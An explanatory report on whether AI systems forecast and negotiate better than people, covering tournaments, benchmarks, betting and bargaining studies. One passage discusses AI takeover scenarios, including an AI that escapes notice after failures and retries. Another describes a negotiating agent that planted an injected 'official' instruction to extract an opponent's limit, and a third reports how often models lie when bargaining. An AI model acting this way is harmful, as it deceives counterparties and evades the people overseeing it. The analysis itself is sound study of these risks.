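The strongest evidence that most people are far from the limit is that a few do much better. The Good Judgment Project, run by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, recruited thousands of volunteers for a forecasting tournament sponsored by an American intelligence research agency. Each year the organisers named the most accurate 2% superforecasters and put them into teams for the following year, according to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*. Mellers and colleagues reported in 2015 that superforecasters could tell which events would happen 300 days ahead as reliably as regular forecasters could 60 days ahead, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026). Sotala cites a figure of 100 days for the regular forecasters,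 which is still a large gap.

If world events behaved like Heninger's pinball, a gap of this size would be very hard to explain. Making the horizon five times longer, from 2.4 bounces to 12, would take measurements about five million times more precise. The superforecasters had no such advantage and could mostly read the same news as everyone else, so regular forecasters must have been failing to use information available to them.

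This doesn't show how much the superforecasters were missing. One reason to think they were missing something is that human forecasters have little time. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), an essay by a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, argues that people often rely on judgement because a full analysis would take too long. In one of its examples, an AI forecaster answered a question about Ethiopia by reading public election results in Amharic, a step most human forecasters would have skipped.

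### Is a small gain really small?

Daniel Reeves, who worked on *Prediction Without Markets*, has suggested that simple models may already be close to the best that anyone can do. In August 2026, Alexander replied in *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* that the gains in that study only look small. In football, a simple model that used the teams' records reduced the error by 0.8 points compared with making the same forecast every time. The market reduced it by another 0.4 points, half as much as the first improvement.

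He also argues that sport is a bad guide to politics, because people design sports to be hard to predict. Nobody would watch a game in which the tallest team automatically won. In the football study, the markets made the best human forecasts, which beat always answering 50% by 0.04 on the Brier score. On the forecasting site Metaculus, where most of the questions are geopolitical, the Pro Forecasters beat it by 0.13. This shows that geopolitics is more predictable than football, but not how much forecasts could still improve. Some of the difference comes from easy questions, such as whether the United States will bomb Canada next month.

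To estimate how much forecasting can still improve, Alexander uses a rough scale on which the average person scores 0, professional superforecasters score about 35, and perfect foresight scores 100. He calculates that AI forecasters would reach about 56 if they improved on the best people by as much as the markets improved on the simple models. A comparison with Samotsvety, a team that has consistently beaten ordinary superforecasters, gives about 65. Both estimates assume that the next advance will be as large as an earlier one, which is the point in dispute, and Alexander doesn't present them as decisive. He puts the chance that AI forecasters will go far beyond the best people at about 70%.

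Alexander makes a stronger point when he argues that even gains of perhaps four to twelve percentage points on prediction markets could have enormous practical value. Suppose a market gives an event a 60% chance, and the best obtainable information puts it at 70%. Correcting the forecast improves its expected Brier score from 0.22 to 0.21, or by less than 5%. But a contract that pays $1 if the event happens costs 60 cents and is worth 70 cents on average, so a buyer who knows this expects a profit of about 17%.

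Goel and colleagues anticipated this objection. They accept that small differences can add up in betting or high-frequency trading, where there are many chances to use them. But they reply that important events are rarer in politics, policy and business, and that a forecast is only one part of a decision that may go wrong for other reasons. Whether a small gain matters also depends on how close the decision is. A government that required at least a 65% chance of success to launch an operation would act differently on a forecast of 60% than on one of 70%, but a government that required 90% would not launch it in either case.

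### Would unpredictability protect people?

Expert pinball players get very high scores even though nobody can predict the ball's motion 12 bounces ahead. Heninger explains that they catch the ball with the flippers and aim it carefully at a ramp that scores points and returns it to them. They keep it away from the parts of the board where its motion is chaotic. He concludes that chaos limits what a player can do. Critics of his argument drew the opposite conclusion, because the players win by playing so that they never need the impossible prediction.

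A player who can correct the ball's path needs even less foresight. Suppose the player could reach into Heninger's machine after every bounce and put the ball back to within a millimetre of its course. The error would grow to about five millimetres by the next bounce, when the player would correct it again. The player could keep the ball between the disks for a thousand bounces without ever being able to predict more than two. Engineers use the same method to confine the hot, unstable gas in experimental fusion reactors. They adjust the magnetic fields very quickly instead of forecasting the gas's motion far ahead.

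Correcting plans frequently can replace long-range prediction, which undermines the claim that unpredictability protects people. Unpredictability may even favour the side that adapts faster, as Sotala expects.

To steer the ball, however, the player has to stay in contact with it and have some means of moving it. AI Impacts notes that people can partly control the weather, for example by seeding clouds, but that they would have to adjust their efforts every day. People, unlike the ball, can also notice that someone is steering them and push back. A planner also has to predict what will happen if it acts in a particular way. This is harder to learn from experience than what will happen anyway, because nobody sees the results of actions not taken. Alexander lists such conditional forecasts among the remaining challenges for AI forecasters.

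Unpredictability rules out some of the more exotic AI takeover stories. In one that AI Impacts describes, an AI system locked in a box says something that slightly changes its listener's tone of voice in the next conversation. This sets off a chain of events, too complex for any human to follow, that ends with the AI system in control of deadly factories. No intelligence could plan such a chain in advance, because a tiny error somewhere along it would grow until the outcome was impossible to predict. But if the AI system can keep talking to people and watching how they react, it doesn't need to plan the whole chain. In that case, restricting its contact with the world would protect people more than chaos would.

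A single person's behavior is also predictable in some ways and not in others. AI Impacts argues that some brain activity is chaotic, and that even the most accurate physically possible copy of a brain would stop matching the original's detailed activity within about a second. An AI system could not use such a copy to find a sentence guaranteed to produce a particular action next week. But people have habits, which the penny-matching machines at Bell Labs could detect with only a few relays. A persuader can also watch someone's reaction and try something else.

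The fewer attempts an AI system has, the more an unpredictable world protects people from it. If people would shut the system down after one failure, any unforeseeable event along the way could ruin its plan. But if it can fail without people noticing and try again, it can learn from each attempt, and its speed matters more than its ability to predict.

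## Do AI systems now forecast better than people?

By late 2026, the best AI forecasters had roughly caught up with the best human forecasters on questions that resolve within a few months. A year earlier they were well behind. The evidence comes mainly from two tournaments and one benchmark, which include almost no questions that take years to resolve.

### Inside an AI forecaster

An AI forecaster is usually an ordinary language model, such as GPT or Claude, with added software that takes it through a long research process. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander describes asking one how likely it was that the rate of colds would halve by 2040. Within two minutes the system, built by the company FutureSearch, had started three helper programs and read 16 websites. After five minutes it answered 7%, citing 212 sources. The forecast cost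 $8. Its reasons included that more than 200 viruses cause colds and that few people were likely to use a nasal spray regularly against a mild illness. A rival system from the company Preseen gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%. The three forecasts are close, and a single outcome in 2040 won't show which forecaster was best.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* outlines a more elaborate process used by Cassi, a British startup. The system breaks a question into smaller ones, writes search queries, and discards irrelevant or outdated results. Several language models then make forecasts, and another model examines their reasoning and produces a final probability. Combining forecasts helps because the models make partly different mistakes. If one has misread the question and another has missed a news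 story, combining their answers may reduce the effect of each error.

Metaculus runs dozens of much simpler bots for comparison. Each one searches the internet, answers the same prompt of about 30 lines five times, and combines the answers. The prompt contains instructions to consider how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, and how the event could happen or fail to happen. It also includes a reminder that the world usually changes slowly.

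*Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) reports that Metaculus ran eight models both with and without extra reasoning. The prompt was always the same, so the comparison is a fairly clean test of whether more reasoning improves a forecast. The version that reasoned more did better in all eight pairs. If extra reasoning made no difference, that would happen once in 256 times, although the pairs aren't fully independent because they all answered the same questions. GPT-5.1's average score rose from 4.6 to 11.3, on a scale where zero means average accuracy for the field.

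### Scoring a forecast

Counting correct answers reveals little about a forecaster, since anyone can correctly predict that the sun will rise. Tournaments therefore compare forecasters on the same questions. To compare the bots with its Pro Forecasters, Metaculus uses a head-to-head score. If the event happens, the bots' score is

100 × ln(bot probability / Pro probability)

where ln is the natural logarithm. If the event doesn't happen, the formula uses the probabilities that each side gave to its not happening. A score of zero means that the two sides did equally well, and a negative score means that the Pros did better.

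Suppose the bots say 80% and the Pros say 81%. If the event happens, the bots lose 100 × ln(0.80/0.81), or about 1.2 points. If it doesn't, the bots gain 100 × ln(0.20/0.19), or about 5.1 points. Larger disagreements have much larger effects:

| Bots say | Pros say | Bots' score if it happens | Bots' score if it doesn't | Bots' average score if the Pros have the true chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
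| 80% | 81% | −1.2 | +5.1 | −0.03 |
| 60% | 80% | −29 | +69 | −9 |
| 1% | 20% | −300 | +21 | −43 |

Being off by one percentage point barely affects a forecaster's average score in the long run, but being certain and wrong lowers it a lot. One loss of 300 points lowers a team's average over 99 questions by three points. The Brier score penalizes such errors less, because the worst possible score on a question is 1, whereas a forecaster who says 0% and is wrong loses infinitely many points on Metaculus's scale.

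### Ten Pros against ten bots

From January to April 2026, 173 bots competed in Metaculus's FutureEval tournament, which had 297 scored questions. These included how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter and what the average American petrol price would be in April. Ten Pros answered 99 of the questions. Metaculus compared them with a team of the ten bots that had done best on the other questions, so that a bot couldn't get onto the team by being lucky on those 99. Each team's forecast for a yes-or-no question was the median of its members' forecasts.

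The bot team scored −1.25 on average, with a 95% confidence interval from −4.87 to 2.37. Wilson, who works at Metaculus, describes this as a narrow win for the Pros that could easily be due to chance. In the second quarter of 2025, the bots had scored −20.03. For scale, if the Pros correctly give an event a 50% chance, bots that forecast 79% lose about 20 points on average, while bots that forecast 58% lose about 1.3.

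The next season was even closer. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, published in December, puts the bot team at −0.26:

| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
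| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | roughly −7 to 6 |

(The last interval was calculated from the reported p-value of 0.935.) The bots had shown no clear improvement during the first four seasons, so the jump between 2025 and 2026 is striking. The difference between spring and summer could easily be due to chance.

These results don't prove that the two sides are equal. If the Pros were 1.25 points better, and scores varied as much from question to question as they did in spring, it would take roughly 800 questions to distinguish that lead from luck, and Metaculus had 99. In spring the Pros gave the better forecast on 64% of the questions, but the bots tended to win by larger margins.

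The Pros and the bots also worked under different conditions. The Pros had three days per question and could see and discuss each other's forecasts. The bots had only the last 90 minutes of that period, and Metaculus hid the Pros' forecasts from them. The short window was hardly a handicap, because the bots finish their research in minutes, and starting late gave them slightly fresher news. Discussion probably helped the Pros more than fresher news helped the bots.

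Metaculus also ranked everyone individually. Pros took nine of the top ten places in spring, and the top four places and six of the top ten in summer. These rankings don't measure people working alone, because the discussion gave each Pro access to nine other expert opinions. Bots benefited from combining forecasts only in the team comparison. The best single bot in spring scored −4.51 against the Pro team, and small teams of the best bots did better. Larger teams did worse because they included weaker bots. A team of all 274 bots in the summer tournament scored −12.08.

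Metaculus (2026) projected in February that major AI models using a standard prompt, without the specialised software of the best bots, would pass its Pro Forecasters by mid-2027. Alexander cites a Metaculus estimate that such software improves forecasts about as much as nine months of progress in the underlying models, which would explain why the best bots matched the Pro Forecasters sooner.

### The Metaculus Cup

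Anyone can enter the Metaculus Cup, which has about fifty questions each season and rewards forecasters who get close to the right answer early and stay there. In spring 2026, people took the first two places and Preseen's bot came third. Metaculus users then put the chance of a bot winning the summer Cup at 15%, according to Astral Codex Ten. A bot won it on 5 September, and other AI systems finished second and fifth.

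Jeffrey Liang, who developed the winning bot, told Hindustan Times that he had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. He beat four startups that had together raised more than $15 million. Hobbyists also built seven of the top ten bots in the spring FutureEval tournament. Forecasting at this level evidently doesn't require a large organisation, as long as someone else has already paid to train the language model.

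Luck plays a large part in a tournament with fifty questions. Midway through the summer Cup, only two people and two bots from the spring top ten were in the top ten again, and one of Preseen's bots had dropped to 40th place. Three AI systems in the top five are harder to attribute to luck than one, but hundreds of people and bots took part, and the human entrants were not necessarily the best in the world. The forecaster who writes Telling the Future and works with Preseen calls such successes "more like exhibition results than stringent head-to-head competitions".

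### ForecastBench and its critics

ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, has many more questions than the Cup. As Epoch AI explains, it uses only questions about events whose outcomes nobody knows yet. Many earlier claims that AI had matched superforecasters relied on backtests, in which a model "forecasts" past events using only information from before they happened. The answer can leak into a backtest if it was in the model's training data, or if a web page that looks old contains a later update. Telling a model to ignore leaked answers doesn't solve the problem, because it can't do so reliably. Live questions prevent these leaks, but researchers have to wait for the answers.

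About half of each system's overall ForecastBench score comes from dataset questions, which software generates from records such as share prices and economic statistics. The other half comes from market questions, taken from prediction markets and forecasting sites. Dataset questions should suit AI systems, because answering them requires looking up a lot of data and working out how often something has happened before. Market questions more often require judgement about unusual events.

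In an earlier update, the Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* put superforecasters ahead by 0.017 on the Brier score, about a year's improvement for AI systems. It projected that AI systems would match superforecasters in November 2026. In July, the institute announced that several systems had probably done so already. Cassi's was the best of them, and also the first named system to rank above the superforecasters on market questions. Its p-value was 0.41, so if it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a gap at least as large in the superforecasters' favour would appear 41% of the time.

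Good Judgment, a company that sells forecasts by human superforecasters, disputes the comparison. Its *Not So Fast* points out that the superforecasters made their predictions in July 2024, with little updating, while the AI systems have kept improving since then. It also objects that the superforecasters mostly worked alone, when they normally work in teams. The superforecasters and the newest AI systems haven't answered the same questions, so the Forecasting Research Institute has to adjust their scores for difficulty. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the matter, but the institute also lists the age of the human forecasts among its own caveats. It planned to collect new ones in autumn 2026.

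Another problem with the market questions is that ForecastBench can show a system the current market price, which is already a good forecast. Good Judgment notes that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown, so the model was doing little more than repeating them. Dominus (2026), in *The copier line*, checked the results of all 527 forecasters that ForecastBench had tested by August. Among those with enough resolved market questions, 442 had scored worse than the price, and none had beaten it by more than chance would explain. With 527 comparisons, about 26 forecasters would pass the usual 5% significance test by luck alone, so Dominus used a stricter one. Cassi and the superforecasters came closest to passing it.

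Cassi's lead on market questions is therefore weak evidence of original insight. But this doesn't show that people have more insight, since neither Cassi nor the superforecasters clearly improved on the market price.

Good Judgment's best evidence that people can still forecast better than AI systems comes from a Financial Times test of predictions about American interest rates. An AI system did about as well as the market, and its written reasoning showed that it had relied heavily on market prices. Superforecasters did better than both. Before the Federal Reserve cut rates in September 2025, they put the chance of a cut at 100%, while the market put it in the low 90s. If the market was at 93%, for example, the superforecasters would have beaten it by 100 × ln(1/0.93), or about 7 points, on Metaculus's score. But the Federal Reserve usually sets rates only eight times a year, so there were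 few decisions to test, and the superforecasters would have lost far more than 7 points on a single wrong forecast of 100%.

In July, Good Judgment could also point out that Metaculus's Pros had beaten the bots "by a large margin" in every quarterly comparison published by then, but the spring tournament has since weakened that argument. FutureEval is better evidence than ForecastBench on whether AI has caught up, because current human experts answered the same questions as the AI systems at about the same time. Parity doesn't settle whether Narayanan and Kapoor are right that people are near the limit of forecasting accuracy, so the results of the next year or two will be more informative.

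### If this happens, what then?

Most questions in forecasting tournaments are about whether something will happen. Someone trying to beat an opponent usually needs a conditional forecast, which gives the probability of one event if another happens. For example, a government might ask how likely a rival is to negotiate if faced with sanctions.

In about late 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Experts there told Alexander in November 2026 that AI systems were probably still worse than the best superforecasters on conditional questions, but didn't want to guess how the systems compared with the average intelligent person. But according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 461*, Cassi is confident in its own system's conditional forecasts and already sells them to institutions. Those sales don't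 show that the forecasts are accurate.

Even an accurate conditional forecast can be misleading for someone choosing what to do. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the economy is already weak before an election. Voters blame the government for a weak economy, so the opposition wins 80% of the time if the economy is weak and 40% of the time if it is strong. Suppose also that a recession follows 70% of the time if the economy was weak and 20% of the time if it was strong, whoever wins. Then

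P(recession, if the opposition wins) = (0.5 × 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4) ≈ 53%

and the same calculation gives about 33% if the government wins. Both forecasts are correct, but voting for the government would do nothing to prevent a recession. The opposition's victory is only a sign that the economy was weak.

To decide how to vote, people need a causal forecast, which estimates what difference the election itself would make. One approach is to hold other conditions fixed, for example by comparing an opposition victory with a government victory in a weak economy. Ten conditions that can each be true or false produce 1,024 combinations, which is too many for a human team but not for an AI system. Alexander writes on Astral Codex Ten that at least one company does something similar, but that no studies show how well it works.

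The Forecasting Research Institute is testing causal forecasts in the strategy game Freeciv because nobody can rerun a real election with a different winner. In the game, researchers can load a saved position, change one thing and see how the result differs. This should show whether AI systems can, in principle, distinguish what causes an outcome from what only signals it, though the game's politics are far simpler than a country's.

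### Forecasts that reach years ahead

A season of the Metaculus Cup lasts four months, and Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* notes that the resolved questions on ForecastBench are also mostly short-range. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the AI forecasting company Mantic, thinks people still have an edge over periods of years, but capable AI forecasters are too new for anyone to have checked this properly. A prediction contest for 2027 will help a little. Astral Codex Ten's *Suggest Questions For The 2027 ACX/Metaculus Prediction Contest* invites AI systems to compete on roughly 35 questions, which must all have answers by the end of that year.

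According to Alexander, the leading human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. One failure he cites is from summer 2026, when they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous open problems in mathematics, by the end of the year. Forecasters usually start from how often something has happened in the past and adjust slightly, which works badly when change is accelerating. Some experts reply that these failures were all one mistake, because a forecaster who underestimates progress in general will get every related question wrong. Either way, an AI system that relied on such forecasts might misjudge how soon a rival system would catch up with it.

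### What does an edge earn?

Betting markets offer a way to measure what better forecasts are worth. Imagine a bettor who can repeatedly bet at even odds and wins 52% of the time. Each time, the bettor stakes 4% of the money available. A win multiplies the total by 1.04 and a loss multiplies it by 0.96, so if the bettor wins exactly 52% of n bets, the total grows by a factor of

(1.04^0.52 × 0.96^0.48)^n ≈ 1.0008^n

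| Number of bets | Typical growth | Chance of ending with less than at the start |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | × 1.01 | 57% |
| 100 | × 1.08 | 46% |
| 1,000 | × 2.2 | 27% |
| 10,000 | × 3,000 | 2% |

After ten bets, the edge barely shows. The bettor is slightly more likely to be behind than ahead, because five wins and five losses leave a small loss. After 10,000 bets, the same edge has made the bettor a fortune.

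The bettor also has to stake the right amount. In 1956 John Kelly, an engineer at Bell Labs, showed how to find the stake that gives the fastest long-run growth. Here it is 4% of the bettor's money. A bettor who stakes 20% each time will typically lose almost everything after 1,000 bets, even with equally good forecasts. AI systems can make this kind of mistake too. Stair AI (2026), a company that sells software for auditing AI agents, had 56 agents bet on the football World Cup. It found that 68% of them would have ended with more money if they had matched the size of their bets to their own stated probabilities. It also found that in 24% of bets, the agents went against the outcome their reasoning most supported.

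In the best-known success, Theo Summer, a cofounder of Preseen, used AI tools to turn $35 into $1.9 million in seven months on Kalshi, an American prediction market, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*. Hindustan Times gives the figure as $1.94 million and calls it the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history. His money grew about 55,000-fold, doubling roughly every two weeks.

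At even odds, the 52% bettor would need around 13,650 bets to do as well, or about 64 a day for seven months. That is far too many for a person to research, but not for software. Summer's real bets must have differed in their odds and size, and some probably had a much larger edge than the 52% bettor's. Still, the calculation shows that such a result doesn't require extraordinary foresight. Alexander thinks speed explains part of the result. A skilled person may need several hours to find a mispriced market and work out a better probability, and can then invest only a few thousand dollars before the price adjusts. An AI system can do this in hundreds of markets every week.

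Large bets are also hard to place, because someone has to take the other side. A 4% stake is $1.40 for a bettor with $35 but almost $78,000 for one with $1.94 million, and few people on Kalshi will accept a bet of that size at a price that is bad for them. When Alexander asked Summer whether he could multiply his money by the same factor again, which would have brought him more than $100 billion, Summer said no. His AI had already taken most of the easy profits, and other people with similar systems had started competing for the rest. FutureSearch, which started with $100,000, gained about 6% on Kalshi between June and September 2026.

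People also naturally hear more about the sixth-best return in a market's history than about the bettors who lost their $35, so one such record can't show how much a typical AI forecaster would earn. Tournament results do make it unlikely that Preseen's success was only luck.

### When there is only one bet

A war or an attempt to seize power offers none of the conditions that made the Kalshi bets so profitable. Nobody can risk only 4% of what they have on a war, wait for the result and try again, so a 52% chance of winning remains only slightly better than even.

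A single large contest may, however, contain many smaller predictions. During a long military campaign, a commander has to guess where the enemy will attack, which roads will flood and which suppliers will be late. A slightly better forecaster could build up a large advantage over many such guesses if no single mistake is fatal and the mistakes are largely independent. If all the plans depend on a particular ally staying loyal, many otherwise good decisions can fail together. A trader has the same problem with a thousand bets that all depend on whether one war ends.

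At present, the clearest advantage of AI forecasters over the best people is that they are cheaper and faster. Human superforecasters can charge more than $10,000 for a forecast and take a week, while FutureSearch charges a few dollars and takes ten minutes. That difference matters a lot to someone who wants to bet on hundreds of markets, but less when there is only one question to answer. A government deciding whether to go to war can easily afford $10,000, although in a fast-moving crisis it may not have a week.

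## Do AI systems negotiate better than people?

A negotiator has to predict what one particular opponent will accept, which is a narrower task than forecasting in a tournament. In the direct tests published so far, AI systems have bargained about as well as people, and GPT-5 did better than trained students when price was the only issue. But even a negotiator who could predict the other side perfectly would gain only a limited amount, because the other side can refuse the deal.

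### What can a negotiator win?

Suppose Ana wants to sell a piano to Ben. A dealer has already offered her $900, so she won't accept less from Ben. Ben can buy an equally good piano in a shop for $1,200, so he won't pay Ana more than that. Both gain from any price in between. At a price p, Ana gains p − 900 and Ben gains 1,200 − p. These gains always add up to $300, which is the surplus, or the value the deal creates compared with no deal.

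If Ben could read Ana's mind, he would offer slightly more than $900 and keep almost all of the $300 surplus. He still couldn't get the piano for $800, because Ana would sell it to the dealer. The dealer's offer is her walk-away option, which negotiators often call a BATNA (best alternative to a negotiated agreement). If a second dealer offers her $1,100, the surplus shrinks to $100, and Ben can't gain more than that, however skilled he is. Ana may therefore gain more from calling a few dealers than from taking a negotiation course.

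A negotiator can also make the surplus larger. Suppose Ben would pay $80 extra to have the piano before the weekend, and Ana could deliver it by then for $30. Adding delivery raises the surplus from $300 to $350, but they can only add it if one of them finds out what the other wants. A negotiator who is better at predicting this can make both sides better off.

Pushing for a larger share risks losing the deal. If Ben offers $910 and refuses to go higher, Ana would gain $10 by accepting, but she may be annoyed enough to sell to the dealer instead, leaving Ben to pay $1,200 in the shop.

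The option to walk away protects people only if they judge its value correctly. If Ben convinced Ana that the dealer never pays what he promises, she might accept $850.

### GPT-5 against business students

In *PieArena*, Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026) had students bargain with GPT-5 at the end of an MBA negotiation course at a leading American business school. In the first exercise, each student tried to sell GPT-5 a property. They negotiated only the price, exchanging written messages for a fixed number of rounds. Of the 89 negotiations, 82 ended in a deal. In a balanced sample of 68 deals, GPT-5 took 60.3% of the surplus on average.

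If Ben, the buyer in the piano example, took 60.3% of the surplus, he would pay about $1,019. That is $31, or 3%, less than the $1,050 he would pay under an even split. The same skill would be worth much more if the gap between the buyer's and seller's limits were wider.

In half of these sessions, GPT-5 had extra software that made it keep track of what the student seemed to want and plan its next message. GPT-5 did significantly better than the students whether or not it had this software, which made no significant difference to its share. The students were always the sellers, though, so the exercise can't fully separate GPT-5's skill from any advantage of being the buyer.

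The second exercise was a job negotiation with seven issues. The students had just been coached on deals of this kind, in which each side gives way on what it cares about least. This time they took 53.8% of the surplus in 40 deals, and GPT-5, with the extra software, took 46.2%. The difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.27). The students did this exercise as homework, so they may also have had more time to prepare, or help they wouldn't have had in class. The two exercises differ in too many ways to show what closed the gap.

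Zhu and colleagues also measured how much surplus two negotiators could create together in another job negotiation. They compared 23 pairs of students with pairs in which both sides were copies of the same model. These are average scores on a normalised scale:

| Who negotiated | Without extra software | With extra software |
|---|---|---|
| Two students | 0.874 | – |
| Two copies of GPT-5 | 0.960 | 0.970 |
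| Two copies of GPT-5.2 | 0.924 | 0.941 |
| Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.800 | 0.903 |
| Two copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.754 | 0.860 |

The last two models did significantly worse than the students without the software, but no model did significantly worse with it. GPT-5 did significantly better than the students with or without the software, but it was negotiating with a copy of itself, which may be easier to understand than a stranger.

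### Bargaining against the clock

Zhu and colleagues tested free conversation. *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?* (Fu, Hanaki and Wang, 2026) used a much simpler game in which players could only make and answer offers. In March 2026, 78 people at the University of Osaka each played ten rounds. One group of 26 played each other, and the other two groups played GPT-5.4.

In each round, two players had to divide 100 points. The first player proposed a split. If the second player refused, they made a counteroffer, and if the first player refused that, they made a final offer. If the second player refused the final offer, both got nothing. Each refusal multiplied the points the first player eventually got by 0.6 and the points the second player got by 0.4.

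If both players cared only about money, they could work out the result backwards from the third stage. There, the second player would accept almost nothing, so the first could keep all 100 points. Waiting for those points would make them worth 100 × 0.6 = 60 to the first player in the second stage, so the second player would have to offer 60 and could keep 40. Those 40 points would be worth 40 × 0.4 = 16 to the second player in the first stage, so the first player could offer 16 and keep 84.

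Almost nobody offered so little. People offered each other about 42 points on average, and GPT-5.4 offered exactly 40 in 253 of its 260 opening offers. People accepted offers below 50 about equally often whether they came from a person (85%) or from GPT-5.4 (86%). They were less generous to the machine when they moved first:

| | Playing against a person | Playing against GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Average opening offer by a person | 41.7 | 38.2 |
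| Person's average earnings when moving first | 51.4 | 56.3 |
| Person's average earnings when moving second | 38.0 | 36.7 |

Averaged over the two roles, people earned 46.5 points against GPT-5.4 and 44.7 against each other, so the AI system was a slightly easier opponent. GPT-5.4 accepted 85% of their opening offers, although these were lower than the offers people made to each other. When it refused, it usually lowered its own score. In its counteroffers, it gave the person 58 points on average and kept 42, which were worth only 16.8 after the delay. Refusing an offer of 30 points to make such a counteroffer would therefore not maximise its score.

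In the third group, each participant had a 50% chance of receiving what GPT-5.4 had earned against somebody else. People in this group accepted 98% of the offers below 50, compared with 86% when nobody received the AI's points. People might resist a company's AI negotiator less than an AI whose earnings go to nobody, if they think of the employees or owners who would lose from a refusal.

The experiment removed one advantage an AI system would normally have. GPT-5.4 had access to earlier offers within a round but to nothing from previous rounds, while the people had ten rounds to learn how it behaved. A system that kept records across rounds could have tried offers of 38 or 36 and measured how many more people refused them.

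Fu and colleagues also describe a 2026 study by Chen and Huang in which human retailers bargained with AI suppliers over wholesale prices and quantities. In most conditions, the results resembled those of bargaining between people. But the AI suppliers got higher prices when the retailers bore the risk of unsold stock and the two sides could exchange only structured offers.

### A program that keeps track of every refusal

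Some of the best evidence on the value of prediction in bargaining comes from a small program written for one game. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had 216 people trade coloured chips in groups of three. They then ran the same games with groups of language models and groups of Bayesian agents, which ran the program written for the game and updated their estimates after each piece of evidence. People never played against machines, so the results compare how much surplus each kind of group created.

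A green chip was worth 50 cents to everyone. Every other colour had a private value for each player, between 10 cents and $1. If blue chips are worth 20 cents to one player and 90 cents to another, both can gain if the first gives the second blue chips in exchange for green ones, but neither knows the other's value.

A Bayesian agent starts by treating all the values that other players might place on a chip as equally likely. Suppose it offers one green chip for one blue chip, and both of the other players refuse. A player who valued blue chips at less than 50 cents would have gained from the trade, so the agent rules out values below 50 cents for both players. It then proposes the trade with the highest expected gain for itself, based on how much it would gain and how likely the others are to accept.

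Qian and colleagues compared each group's total gain with the most a planner who knew all the values could have achieved. In the version with three colours, people reached 59% of this maximum and GPT-4o reached 62%. The Bayesian agents reached 74–80%, depending on the number of colours, although the other players often refused their proposals. Gemini 1.5 Pro reached 42–45%. Both language models date from May 2024, so these scores are a poor guide to current systems.

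People and GPT-4o reached similar totals by trading differently. People tended to offer about as many chips as they asked for, which they often described as fair. GPT-4o was more generous, sometimes offering as many as five chips for one, and other copies of GPT-4o usually accepted. A tougher opponent could have exploited this generosity, but the experiment had no mixed groups.

For the same reason, the Bayesian agents' lead doesn't show that they would beat people. The agents assumed that everyone accepts any trade that brings even a small gain, which was true in their own groups. But people often refuse a profitable trade that seems unfair. An agent that took such a refusal as evidence of a high private value would misjudge the person, and its later forecasts would get worse.

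### When AI systems bargain with each other

Much larger studies have had AI systems negotiate with each other. These studies show which tactics and models do better in that setting, but they are only indirect evidence of how AI systems would do against people.

In a competition at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, 278 people from more than 40 countries wrote instructions for AI negotiators. Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, analysed the 180,098 negotiations that followed, which covered sales, rental contracts and job offers. They used another AI model to rate how warm and how dominant each set of instructions was. A warm negotiator was friendly and tried to understand the other side, a dominant one pressed its own interests, and the same negotiator could be both.

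Dominant agents won more of the surplus when they reached a deal, but their negotiations dragged on, and long conversations were more likely to fail. Warm agents reached deals more often and ended up with more overall, although they earned fewer points in the deals that they did reach. To see how this can happen, compare two agents by

average gain = chance of a deal × share of the surplus

An agent that takes 70% of the surplus but reaches a deal only 60% of the time averages 42%. One that takes 50% and reaches a deal 95% of the time averages 47.5%. (These numbers are illustrative.)

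GlobeNewswire (2026) describes an agent called "The Art of the Deal", whose designer told it to use ruthless tactics and ignore fairness. Other agents walked away so often that it struggled to win much for itself. A more successful agent, "Therapist 2.0", had instructions to build rapport above all and then use everything it learned to get as much as possible from the deal.

Another agent, "Inject+Voss", had something close to Ben's mind-reading. It sent its opponent what looked like an official instruction to list three offers, from the opening offer to the best and final one, and promised that nobody on the other side would see the answer. Many language models follow instructions wherever they come from, so this could make an opponent reveal its limit. Inject+Voss was among the best agents at claiming value, but it was in the bottom 12% for opponent satisfaction, which counted against it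 in the overall ranking.

A person would probably recognise such a request as a trick, so an AI system that bargains for a company may be vulnerable to an attack that wouldn't work on the employee it replaced.

Lying was a more ordinary tactic. When Zhu and colleagues had different models bargain with each other without the extra software, Gemini 3 Pro's lie rate was about 40%, GPT-5.2's about 34% and Grok 4's about 11%. Claude Sonnet 4.5's was 23% in deals with several issues and 50% when the only issue was price. A seller's claim to have another offer is hard to check, and negotiators have little else to discuss when price is the only issue. Models that lied more than their opponents took slightly more of the surplus, while models with better reputation scores took less.

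### Losing without noticing

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), AI agents bought and sold real belongings for 69 of the company's employees. An AI system first interviewed each employee about what they wanted to sell and buy, and then the agents bargained without human help. In the version of the market whose trades were honored, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, for items including a snowboard and 19 ping-pong balls.

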